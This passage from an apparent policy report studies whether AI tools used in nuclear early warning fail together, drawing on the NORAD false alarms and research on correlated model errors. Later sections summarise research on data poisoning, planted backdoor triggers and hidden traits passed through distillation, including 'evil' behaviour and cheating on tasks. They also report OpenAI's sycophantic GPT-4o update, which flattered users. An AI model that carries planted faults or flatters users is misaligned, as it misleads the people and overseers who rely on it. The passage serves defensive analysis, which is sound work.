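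The events of June 1980 give this argument considerable support. NORAD sent the constant messages to make communications more reliable, but they let the faulty chip produce false attack warnings. The procedures for ending a false alarm also added to the activity. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference on 3 June partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Calling the conference automatically triggered other precautions. An airborne command post in the Pacific prepared for takeoff, then took off after NORAD had confirmed that no attack was under way.

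According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan also thought officials blamed cheap chips and individual mistakes when the deeper problem was the design of the command system. He pointed out that the false alarms could have been much more dangerous during Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

Brown had made the opposite case in 1979, long before Sagan's book. In the memorandum that Odom forwarded, he told Carter that the incident was reassuring because redundant warning paths had given officers the basis for a correct decision. Hart and Goldwater reached a similar conclusion about the 1980 alarms, writing that the equipment produced false information but people evaluated it correctly and prevented any irrevocable reaction. Brown was defending his own department, and after the June alarms he told Carter that his confidence in the computers had weakened further. But he was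 right about the redundant paths. Officers identified the false alarms quickly because they had sensor data that had not passed through the faulty part of the system.

Much of the disagreement comes from using "redundancy" for two different arrangements. A direct line from a satellite to SAC bypassed NORAD's computers and could expose their errors. An extra screen fed by those computers could only repeat the error and show it to another group with authority to alert their forces. Sagan's warning applies most strongly to the extra screens, and Brown's defence to the direct lines. Direct lines also add complexity, so Sagan's warning has some force there too, but in 1979 and 1980 they clearly did more good than harm. A second AI tool built on the same model would be closer to an extra screen than to a direct line.

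### What so few cases can show

These incidents show that warning systems can fail from a shared cause that their operators are unaware of. SAC learned that its lines shared a relay station when the lines went dead. NORAD could not see its own outgoing messages until after a fault in them had put bombers on alert. Investigators could not fully explain the 1979 failure.

Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences on sensor readings or equipment changes in 1979 and the first half of 1980, and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Only four events in that period led to a threat assessment conference. One was a falling rocket body that a radar misidentified as a missile, and one was a Soviet training launch. The other two were the test data of November 1979 and the faulty chip of June 1980. Half of the most serious alarms therefore came from computer equipment that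 several command posts relied on, but two events in eighteen months are far too few to estimate a failure rate or β.

The records are also incomplete. Before June 1980 NORAD did not count instances of false data produced by its own computers and communications equipment, and its spokesmen could say only that it might happen two or three times a year. The public did not learn of the 28 May event until decades later. False alarms are much easier to find than misses, because an alarm sends crews to their aircraft, while a launch missed by every channel might leave no record. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers who dismissed the false data so efficiently could have recognised a real attack that came just after it.

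People still disagree about how dangerous the incidents were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980. Five years later, GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both statements can be true, since starting bomber engines is far short of ordering an attack. But both describe false alarms that happened when there was no acute crisis between the superpowers, so they provide little evidence of how officers would have reacted during one.

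Relay stations, radars and chips fail for reasons unrelated to how a neural network learns, so the incidents are not evidence that AI models make the same mistakes.

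## Measurements of how often AI models make the same mistakes

Since 2025, several groups have counted how often AI models err on the same exam questions, forecasts of world events, photographs and, in one case, imaging-sensor data. Most found far more shared errors than independent models would produce. They disagree about how much of this comes from the models and how much from some questions being hard for everyone.

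### Matching wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study, covering more than 350 models. It uses results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. Stanford's leaderboard, HELM, had answers from 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. The other, run by the company Hugging Face, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two picked the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

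When two models both got a question on the HELM leaderboard wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent for random picks among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard they did so 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent by chance. Almost every pair of models matched more often than chance on both leaderboards. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.87 percent of cases, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Such close agreement is hard to explain unless the two models share an origin, yet a buyer going by company names would have counted them as separate sources.

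More accurate models agreed more often with other models' wrong answers. On HELM, a model one standard deviation more accurate than average did so about 5 percentage points more often. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for shared providers, so it is not only because the best models come from the same few companies.

How often two models give the same answer when both are wrong is a separate measure from how often both are wrong. Two models could rarely be wrong together and still always match when they are. The rate of matching is uninformative for a yes-or-no alarm, because two wrong channels have to agree. It matters for questions with many possible answers, such as why a missile brigade has left its base, because two identical wrong explanations look like confirmation.

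Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of such questions correctly, and each question has three wrong options. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4 percent of questions, and their wrong answers match a third of the time. An answer they agree on is then wrong about 2 percent of the time. If their wrong answers match 60 percent of the time instead, that error rate rises to 3.6 percent. If they are also both wrong on 10 percent of questions, it rises to 8 percent. In this example, the increase in how often both models are wrong raises the error rate more than the increase in how often their wrong answers match.

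Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will both be right on 81 percent of questions by chance, so raw agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. Their measure is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

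where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than that, and 1 means complete agreement. The measure also takes account of how much probability each model gives to each option.

They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the higher κ was. The trend also appeared within individual subjects, and it was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. But the 130 models came from the same Hugging Face leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used, so the two studies are not fully independent.

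The multiple-choice format produces some shared error. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Beyond overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter and not the question. It depended mostly on one very small model, and after Ali corrected for it only a borderline excess remained. This kind of agreement would not carry over to a tool that summarises intelligence, which does not choose between lettered answers.

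Shared errors also make one model a poor checker of another. When Kim and colleagues used a strong model to grade weaker ones, it overestimated their accuracy because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. Goel and colleagues found that all nine models they tested as graders gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled the grader's own, even after controlling for accuracy. If a ministry had one model review another's intelligence summaries, the review would be least likely to catch the errors the two models share.

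### Forecasts of world events

Forecasting is closer to the work of intelligence staff than answering exam questions is. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to three models from different companies: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The questions had already been resolved, so Spiro could calculate each model's error by subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the probability it gave. The correlations between pairs of models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, with a mean of 0.77.

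By the formula for the effective number of sources, three forecasts with that correlation are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent ones. An analyst who consulted all three companies' models would have gained little over consulting one. All three also overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. Averaging the forecasts would not remove this overestimate.

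The 0.77 correlation is weaker evidence of a shared flaw than it looks, because every model's error on a question is calculated from the same outcome. Suppose two people who have never met pick probabilities at random, averaging 40 percent with a standard deviation of 20 points, on questions where 40 percent of the answers turn out to be yes. Their errors would have a correlation of about 0.86, even though they share no misconception. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, not from these 568 questions. The figure of 1.2 is still a fair guide to how little averaging helps, but it doesn't show that the models share mistaken beliefs about the world.

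Some of the error was avoidable, though, because people could foresee much of what the models missed. The Metaculus community's squared error on the same questions was about half the best model's.

Some models' training data may also have included the outcomes, since the questions go back to 2019. Spiro removed the questions on which all three models were very confident and right, and the correlation across the remaining 414 was 0.78. A bigger limitation is that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024 and are several generations behind current models.

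Results for newer models are mixed. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) compared five more recent models, and a sixth adapted for forecasting, on Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025. The strongest general models still made tightly correlated predictions, while those of Grok 4 and the adapted model were less correlated with the rest. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far several models' responses deviated on 62 tasks. Claude and Gemini deviated least, and their deviations were almost uncorrelated (0.12), while the average correlation among the weaker models was 0.90. Sixty-two tasks is a small sample, but the result shows that the best models do not always fail most alike, and that two leading models from different companies can have different weak points.

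### When every model fails

Chen counted how often a whole group of models failed together, which pairwise figures cannot show. The group had 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from the United States and DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.7 from China. All 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2 percent) from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems.

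Chen then calculated the rate that the pairwise correlations would have predicted. A standard statistical model gave 2.1 percent using one average correlation for all pairs, and 2.3 percent using a separate correlation for each pair. The observed rate was more than twice as high. The gap grew with the size of the group, from nothing for two models to a factor of 2.5 for all 67.

The best single model solved 83.6 percent of the problems and failed on about 54. On 17 of those, nearly a third, all of the other 66 models failed too. Including weaker models did not raise this count, because adding a model cannot increase the number of problems that every model gets wrong.

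| Test | Questions | Every model wrong | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 330 | 17 (5.2%) | 3.0–8.1% |
| Harder competition mathematics | 298 | 13 (4.4%) | 2.3–7.3% |
| Competitive programming (18 models) | 63 | 5 (7.9%) | 2.6–17.6% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice (52 models) | 130 | 0 | under 3% |
| Graduate science, same source, no options given | 79 | 10 (12.7%) | 6.2–22.0% |

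The last two rows show how much the format matters. When Chen removed the options from the science questions and the models had to write their own answers, the share of questions that every model got wrong rose from zero to one in eight. Multiple choice rarely reveals such failures in a large group, because some models will probably guess correctly. If 52 models knew nothing and each guessed independently among four options, the chance of all of them missing would be about one in three million. Multiple-choice tests can therefore hide how often every model lacks the knowledge to answer. They can also exaggerate how often wrong answers match, because models may prefer certain letters.

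Chen's counts are small, so the intervals are wide, and marking errors could have inflated the counts. If the official answer to a problem is wrong, or the marking program rejects a correct answer written in an unusual form, every model appears to fail. Chen had already re-marked all the answers after finding that an earlier program had misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. If ten of the 17 failures were marking errors, the rate would drop to 2.1 percent and most of the excess over the prediction would disappear. Similar results on programming make that less likely, because Chen ran the models' code against tests instead of comparing written answers. But there were only five programming problems that every model failed.

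### Photographs and sensor data

Armed forces also want AI to read images. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about pictures. They came from eight families, meaning lines of models with a common design and training method. On VQAv2, a set of 20,001 questions about everyday photographs, the average correlation between models' scores was 0.67 within the same family and 0.53 across different families. Bugaud estimated that the 17 models were worth 2.9 independent voters on this test, and between 2.5 and 3.6 across all three tests in the study. The stricter formula used for Spiro's forecasts would give fewer than two.

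All 17 models were wrong on 1.1 percent of the VQAv2 questions. If their errors were independent, this would happen on fewer than one in a hundred billion questions, so assuming independence is useless for estimating shared errors in a group this size. On another 2.5 percent of questions, the best model was right but the others outvoted it. Five of the 17 models belonged to one family, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, and some of those were variants of the same model, which makes the group look more alike than a carefully chosen one would. All the models were fairly small by the standards of late 2026.

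The evidence nearest to a military sensor comes from hyperspectral imaging, which records many narrow bands of wavelength for each point in a scene. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) trained ten kinds of classifier on parts of one such image and tested them on other parts. The classifiers varied widely in design and accuracy, but the pixels that any two got wrong overlapped by 47 percent on average, and by 54 percent among the four best. In one run, all ten misclassified the same 1,779 pixels. When training was repeated from five different random starting points, all ten misclassified 1,156 of those pixels every time.

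Almost all of these pixels belonged to two types of ground cover that the classifiers confused because their spectra were similar. Changing the software would not help much if the instrument records nearly the same light from both materials. A different kind of sensor might help, which is the reasoning behind dual phenomenology. The ten classifiers were not language models and did not descend from one foundation model, so a common provider cannot explain their shared errors.

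### Are some questions just hard?

The hyperspectral result points to the main objection to all these figures, which is that AI models can fail together solely because some questions are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee made this argument about software. The chance baselines that Kim and Goel and their colleagues used treat all questions as equally hard.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards to allow for difficulty. (Nikhil Garg was an author of Kim's paper too.) They used item response theory, a method from exam design, in which the probability that model j gets item i right is

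Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Φ turns the total into a probability. The method counts each answer option as a separate item, so it can also allow for wrong answers that all the models tend to choose. After the method was fitted, the test was whether models still agreed more than it predicted.

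Accounting for question difficulty removed most of the excess agreement between models, and for some pairs the excess became slightly negative. The high correlations returned when the same method was run without the difficulty term. Much of the similarity between models that earlier studies reported could therefore come from differences in question difficulty.

The second experiment by Jo and colleagues complicates the conclusion for both sides, because the measured correlation depends on which models are included. Analysts can't observe a question's difficulty directly, so they infer it from which models fail the question. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, those models looked independent of one another, though they probably share much of their design and training data. Correlation among the OpenAI models appeared as the researchers added other companies' models.

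Two identical copies of a model, for example, fail exactly the same questions. An analyst with no other models to compare would label those questions impossible and the rest easy, and would then find no agreement left to explain. Jo and colleagues prove more generally that, for any pattern of joint errors, some description of the questions is detailed enough to make the models look independent. Finding no excess agreement can therefore mean either that the models share no weakness or that every model in the sample has the same weakness.

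Jo and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right for HELM. For Hugging Face, they concluded that some of the similarity is real, because the models fell into two clusters that matched the models' developers and families better than their strengths in particular subjects.

Another way to account for question difficulty is to compare related and unrelated pairs of models on the same questions. Questions that are hard for every model raise the correlation for both kinds of pair, so they cannot easily explain a gap between them. After allowing for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that models on Hugging Face matched on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and about 8 points more often if they had the same architecture. Bugaud's correlations for images show a similar gap, at 0.67 for related pairs and 0.53 for unrelated pairs. Chen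 found correlations of 0.53 within model families and 0.46 between them on a test across several subjects, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder test.

These gaps are modest, but they are good evidence that related models share more errors than unrelated ones. Most of the correlation is also present between models from different companies, where the measurements cannot separate the effect of hard questions from that of tendencies common to all current models.

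Tieman and Markou (2026) partly separated them in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They tested 38 models, some as recent as GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. Pairs still gave the same wrong answer more often than these estimates predicted. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the excess was 0.17 among pairs whose ordinary writing was most similar in structure and 0.09 among pairs whose writing differed most. But the estimates don't account for some questions being harder for all models, so the result only partly meets the objection.

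The safety of a redundant system depends more on how often its parts fail together than on why they do. If an ambiguous event is hard for two tools, both will tend to get it wrong, even if their errors are independent once the event's difficulty is taken into account. That independence does not help the officer relying on them. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how little protection it gives. They repeatedly asked 15 small models for rough numerical estimates on 529 questions. Each model's answers to a question scattered independently around its typical answer, but that typical answer was often badly wrong. Differences between questions in how wrong it was accounted for about 91 percent of the variation in error. Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by only 1.7 percent in the median case. If the answers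 had scattered around the truth, averaging would have reduced it by 74 to 79 percent.

Different models were also wrong on the same questions and in the same direction, with correlations of about 0.6 to 0.7 once the researchers limited the influence of extreme values. Faulty official answers were not the main reason, since leaving out the 5.5 percent of questions flagged by an audit changed the models' average errors by about 5 percent.

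Correlated errors also occur outside language models, in forecasts of infectious disease. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) found that pooling many forecasting models removed 34 percent of the error, compared with the 97 percent that theory predicts for independent, unbiased models. The gap arose mostly because the models' errors were so closely correlated.

The objection weakens the case for blaming shared foundation models. If an event is hard for every model, two tools from unrelated providers may both fail on it almost as often as two tools from the same provider. The objection also changes the remedy, because a second provider helps with a flaw specific to one model but not with an event that the data leave ambiguous, which requires different data.

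### Fewer errors, more of them shared

Kim and Goel and their colleagues both found that better models share more of their errors. As in the earlier β example, more accurate models can still fail together less often. The figures in this illustration are invented:

| | Older pair | Newer pair |
|---|---|---|
| Each model wrong | 10% | 2% |
| Both wrong, if errors were independent | 1% | 0.04% |
| Both wrong in fact | 1.5% | 1% |
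| Actual rate compared with independent rate | 1.5 times | 25 times |
| Second model wrong when the first is | 15% | 50% |
| Exactly one model wrong | 17% | 2% |

The newer pair is safer because its two models are both wrong a third less often, even though their errors are much more closely correlated. Two models can never both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong, so if each newer model erred less than 1.5 percent of the time, even two identical copies would fail together less often than the older pair. A ministry would therefore be making a mistake if it kept weaker models just to keep the correlation low.

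Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which employers used AI to rank applicants. Employers made the best hires when each used the latest model from a different company. These models made more correlated errors than models chosen at random, but their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

The newer pair gives less warning of its errors, because only half of one model's errors show up as a disagreement with the other, compared with 85 percent in the older pair. Staff would see the newer models disagree in one case in 50 and might reasonably come to trust them. If they multiplied the error rates, they would expect both models to fail together once in 2,500 cases, but the actual rate is once in 100.

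Overestimating what the models' agreement is worth can cancel the benefit of better models and even make the system less safe. Suppose a human review catches half of the older pair's joint errors, so that joint errors get through in 0.75 percent of cases. If the ministry buys the newer models and drops the review because they so rarely disagree, joint errors get through in 1 percent of cases.

The example also assumes that accuracy improves evenly across cases. A model's average error rate can fall because it makes fewer mistakes on common cases, even if it does no better on the unusual ones that matter for nuclear warning.

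### How far exam questions are from warning data

None of these percentages can serve as β for a pair of warning channels. Chen's rate of total failure ranged from zero to 12.7 percent depending on the subject and format. The test writers also chose how many hard questions to include, whereas a warning system must assess whatever events occur, which are mostly routine with an occasional very odd one.

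The tests are also too small to measure rare joint false alarms. Even if Chen had found no total failures in 330 problems, the true rate could have been nearly 1 percent.

The tasks tested also differ from those in nuclear warning. Language models' answers to exam questions provide little evidence about the rule-based software that processes infrared and radar data. They are more relevant to tools that summarise reports, translate intercepts or judge an adversary's intentions. Metaculus questions are closer to judging intentions than mathematics problems are, but their answers eventually become known, whereas intelligence staff may never find out whether an exercise was cover for something else. Everyday photographs are quite different from satellite images of a missile base. The hyperspectral image is real sensor data, but the classifiers had to identify what grew or stood on the ground,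 with no time pressure and nobody trying to deceive them.

Finally, most of these studies tested models with few of the instructions, documents, databases and human editors that military products add. Tieman and Markou point out that such additions could make models' behaviour either more similar or less similar. Two tools built on different models might share more errors than the models do alone if both tools are given the same intelligence file, while two tools built on one model might share fewer if they are given different files.

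The measurements give good reason not to treat agreement between two AI tools as independent confirmation, even if the tools come from different companies. A defence ministry could run its candidate tools on all its records of test launches, exercises and past false alarms, and count how often every tool is wrong about the same event.

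## Experiments on why models share faults

The remedy for a shared fault depends on its source. A defence ministry can buy from a second company if the fault lies in one company's model, but changing supplier may not help if the fault comes from text that every company trains on. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same provider or architecture share more errors. Comparing finished models cannot establish the cause, but experiments that change one part of the training at a time can.

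### Adapting one model to many tasks

Two tools share a fault most directly when they use the same weights. Shared weights would matter less if fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task, removed the faults.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a simple case to explain why a fault can survive. Suppose a model classifies an input x by the weighted sum w·x, where w is its list of weights. Each step of fine-tuning on an example xᵢ with the correct label yᵢ changes the weights by a multiple of

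(σ(w·xᵢ) − yᵢ) xᵢ

where σ turns the sum into a probability. The bracket is a single number, the size of the model's error, so the change always points along xᵢ. If some feature is absent from all the new examples, no step alters the weight on that feature, and the model goes on responding to it as before.

Neural networks are more complicated, so Salman and colleagues tested the idea on image classifiers. They trained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, after adding a yellow square to some of the pictures of dogs. Then they fine-tuned it for other tasks, using pictures without squares. Adding a square to a new picture could still make the network misclassify it. The fault was weaker when they fine-tuned every layer than when they fine-tuned only the last. They also added squares to randomly chosen pictures in the fine-tuning data, so that a square no longer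 predicted anything. This removed the fault when they fine-tuned every layer, but not when they fine-tuned only the last.

A fault that nobody had planted also survived fine-tuning. Networks trained on ordinary ImageNet images associate round yellow shapes with tennis balls. They stayed sensitive to those shapes after fine-tuning on a dataset with no tennis-ball category, while networks trained from scratch on that dataset did not react to them.

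*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) is the clearest test of why language models share faults. It measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, in which a number mentioned in a question pulls the answer toward it. An intelligence tool with this bias might overestimate a missile count because the question suggested a high figure. The researchers fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instruction examples, repeating each combination three times. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same examples, which suggests that the biases come mainly from pretraining.

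The resemblance was loose. On a standard measure of how well groups separate, with a maximum of 1, grouping by base model scored 0.10, grouping by instruction set 0.03 and random grouping 0.01. Fine-tuned versions of two other base models, Llama 2 and Mistral, showed the same pattern, so it is less likely to be a fluke. But OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as in training text, and all four models are small and old by the standards of 2026.

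Inherited weaknesses also show up in finished tools. CLIP is a model that relates pictures to text, and developers build many image tools on it. Massiceti, Longden and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users*, tested 25 versions of CLIP and found that accuracy was on average 15 percentage points lower on photographs taken by blind and partially sighted people than on pictures from the web. Three tools built on CLIP, one for finding objects, one for outlining them and one for generating pictures, also performed worse for these users. In some cases, as few as five example pictures reduced the problem.

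Other experiments suggest a larger role for the fine-tuning data. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) studied two classification tasks, including guessing people's occupations from their online biographies. Bias in the fine-tuning data explained most of the variation in the final bias. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) found that image models inherit faults, but that fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data can correct them.

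These findings are consistent if fine-tuning mainly corrects faults that its examples trigger. Adapting a model on a classified archive could plausibly remove faults that appear during exercises, test launches and false alarms, but is unlikely to remove a fault that would appear only in a real attack or an unprecedented crisis. Two tools adapted on the same archive would also share any mistakes in it.

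Shared weights are a problem among models from the same provider, so using a second provider should help, unless both providers built on the same openly released model.

### Training on the same text

Companies that train models from scratch still collect much of their text from the same public web. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier work by Bommasani and co-authors that supports a "component sharing hypothesis" that models trained on the same data tend to fail the same people. Shared training text might explain the high error correlations Spiro found between three companies' forecasts, but so might questions that are hard for everyone.

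A clean test would be to train the same model design several times, on texts that overlap to different degrees, and count the errors the resulting models share. Itzhak and colleagues considered training one model on different collections of text but judged it too costly. The case that overlapping training text leads models to share errors is therefore plausible but mostly indirect.

If common training text does cause shared faults, it affects several providers at once, so using a second provider offers limited protection. Fine-tuning on classified data could correct a misconception that a ministry knows about, such as an outdated account of how a rival disperses its missiles, but it would cover very little of what a model learns from the web. Customers also cannot easily check what the model learned there. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that armed forces adapting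 commercial models cannot trace the data and human labour behind them, although traceability is a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. They did not test whether weaknesses survive military adaptation, but without records of the training data a ministry could not tell whether two suppliers had used the same material.

### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation can spread faults between companies, because a student model trained on a teacher's wrong answers learns to repeat them. Developers routinely fine-tune open models on the output of a few leading ones, according to *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026), and US officials accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models. In 2025 Alex Cloud and co-authors reported an effect, which they named subliminal learning, that can pass on faults even when the bad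 answers are removed from the training data.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. The experimenters tell a teacher model that it loves an animal, such as cats, and ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. They fine-tune a student model on the remaining lists. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher and never sees the instruction about cats.
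4. They ask the student, in fifty different wordings, for its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal. Cloud and co-authors found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only a few animals in Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B. Traits largely failed to pass between different base models, so they concluded that a trait passes through numbers only if teacher and student share a base model. One proposed explanation is that raising the probability of a word such as "owl" inside a model also raises the probability of certain unrelated words or numbers. If those links differ between base models, a student with a different base would not pick up the signal.

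Traits that would matter in a warning centre can pass between models in the same way as a fondness for cats. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the transfer of a new skill, a hidden planted behaviour and a tendency to cheat on tasks, although the results depended heavily on the set-up. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the effect in models that read pictures as well as text. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to be evil. Its students gave unsafe answers 11 percent of the time after 10,000 training examples and 34 percent after 40,000, compared with 2 percent for a control. A small trial of a dataset could therefore miss a trait that the full dataset would pass on.

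The effect's robustness depends on how the student model is trained. Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on whose size is set by a number called its rank. Nief and colleagues found that traits passed best at intermediate ranks and not at all when they retrained all the weights. The trait also usually faded if the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA.

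Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, showed that part of this conclusion came from using the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank. With the best rate for each rank, the smallest add-ons passed the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 lists of numbers, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87 percent of the time, while a fully retrained student did so only 3 percent of the time. With 500,000 lists, the fully retrained student also acquired a strong preference. The effect can therefore occur without LoRA, but LoRA produces it with much less data. Contractors who choose LoRA because it is cheap and disturbs the original model least are also choosing the method that passes hidden traits most easily.

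Using a different base model is a useful but incomplete safeguard. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. Dong and colleagues also found transfer, after subtracting what a student learned from an ordinary teacher. Ordinary prose may carry traits further than numbers do. Feng and colleagues describe a variant called phantom transfer, in which the teacher answers everyday questions and a filter removes every answer that refers to the teacher's preference. The preference still reaches students with other base models, probably because the remaining answers keep faint traces of it in their meaning.

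Distillation can therefore give several providers' models the same fault, even if the models don't share weights. Fine-tuning on classified data might weaken a hidden trait, because changed instructions easily suppressed one in Nief and colleagues' experiments. But a ministry could not choose examples to remove a trait it did not know about, and visible errors copied from a teacher model would be as hard to remove as any other inherited fault.

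### A few planted documents

An adversary could also put a fault into public text and wait for companies to collect it for training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents whatever the model's size. Researchers had assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model is an enormous amount. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights), and planted documents meant to make a model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

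One hundred documents did not produce the fault. With 250, models of every size acquired it, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. At 0.1 percent, a figure used in earlier work, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length for that model. The models wrote normally when the phrase was absent, so ordinary tests could easily miss the fault.

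The experiment by Souly and colleagues is also the best experimental evidence that common text can cause common faults, since separately trained models of four sizes all acquired the same fault from a few hundred similar documents. However, the models had similar designs and were far smaller than today's leading ones. The fault, producing gibberish, is also easy to notice, while an adversary would presumably want a subtle misjudgement. Souly and colleagues did get comparable results with two less obvious faults, switching languages and complying with harmful requests.

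Planted documents could affect every provider that collects them. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened the fault, but *Malice in Agentland* (2025) found that planted faults still worked more than 90 percent of the time after fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples. Adapting a model on classified data therefore does not reliably remove a planted fault. Models can also be deceived after training, and inputs that mislead one model sometimes mislead others.

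### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites, is the best-known suspected attempt to influence models through public text. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested chatbots from ten companies on 15 of the network's false stories. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously* reports that the chatbots repeated the stories in about 34 percent of their answers and gave no real answer in another 18 percent.

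*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes the size of the effect and its cause. In April 2025 its researchers, working in Manchester and Bern, put 13 prompts to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 5 percent of the answers supported a false claim, and 8 percent cited the network, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed or unverified. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for choosing obscure ones designed to get around safety filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation.

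All 34 citations of the network came from narrow questions about details that reliable outlets had not covered, and none came from questions about widely debunked stories. The researchers call such gaps data voids, and argue that chatbots use poor sources when they find no good ones. The lower figure is probably the better guide to ordinary questions. It is less reassuring about a nuclear crisis, because the first hours after an unexplained explosion at a missile base would be a data void. More than one chatbot also supported false claims in response to the same prompts, so checking a second provider's chatbot would not always have exposed the mistake.

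The four chatbots could search the web, and the citations apparently came from those searches. A tool on a closed military network would not have that weakness unless staff gave it web material to summarise. If they did, fine-tuning on classified data would help only as far as it trained the tool to discount such sources.

### One update, many tools

A provider can also introduce a fault into a model that was working well. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

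OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the fault got past testing. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It did well on standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

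This was a consumer product, but a similar fault in a warning centre would be dangerous. A sycophantic tool would tend to agree with an officer who already feared an attack, and tools in other commands with the same update would do the same for their own officers. If a less obvious change to the model made several tools begin to rate a rival's activity as more threatening on the same day, analysts might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the rival's behaviour had changed.

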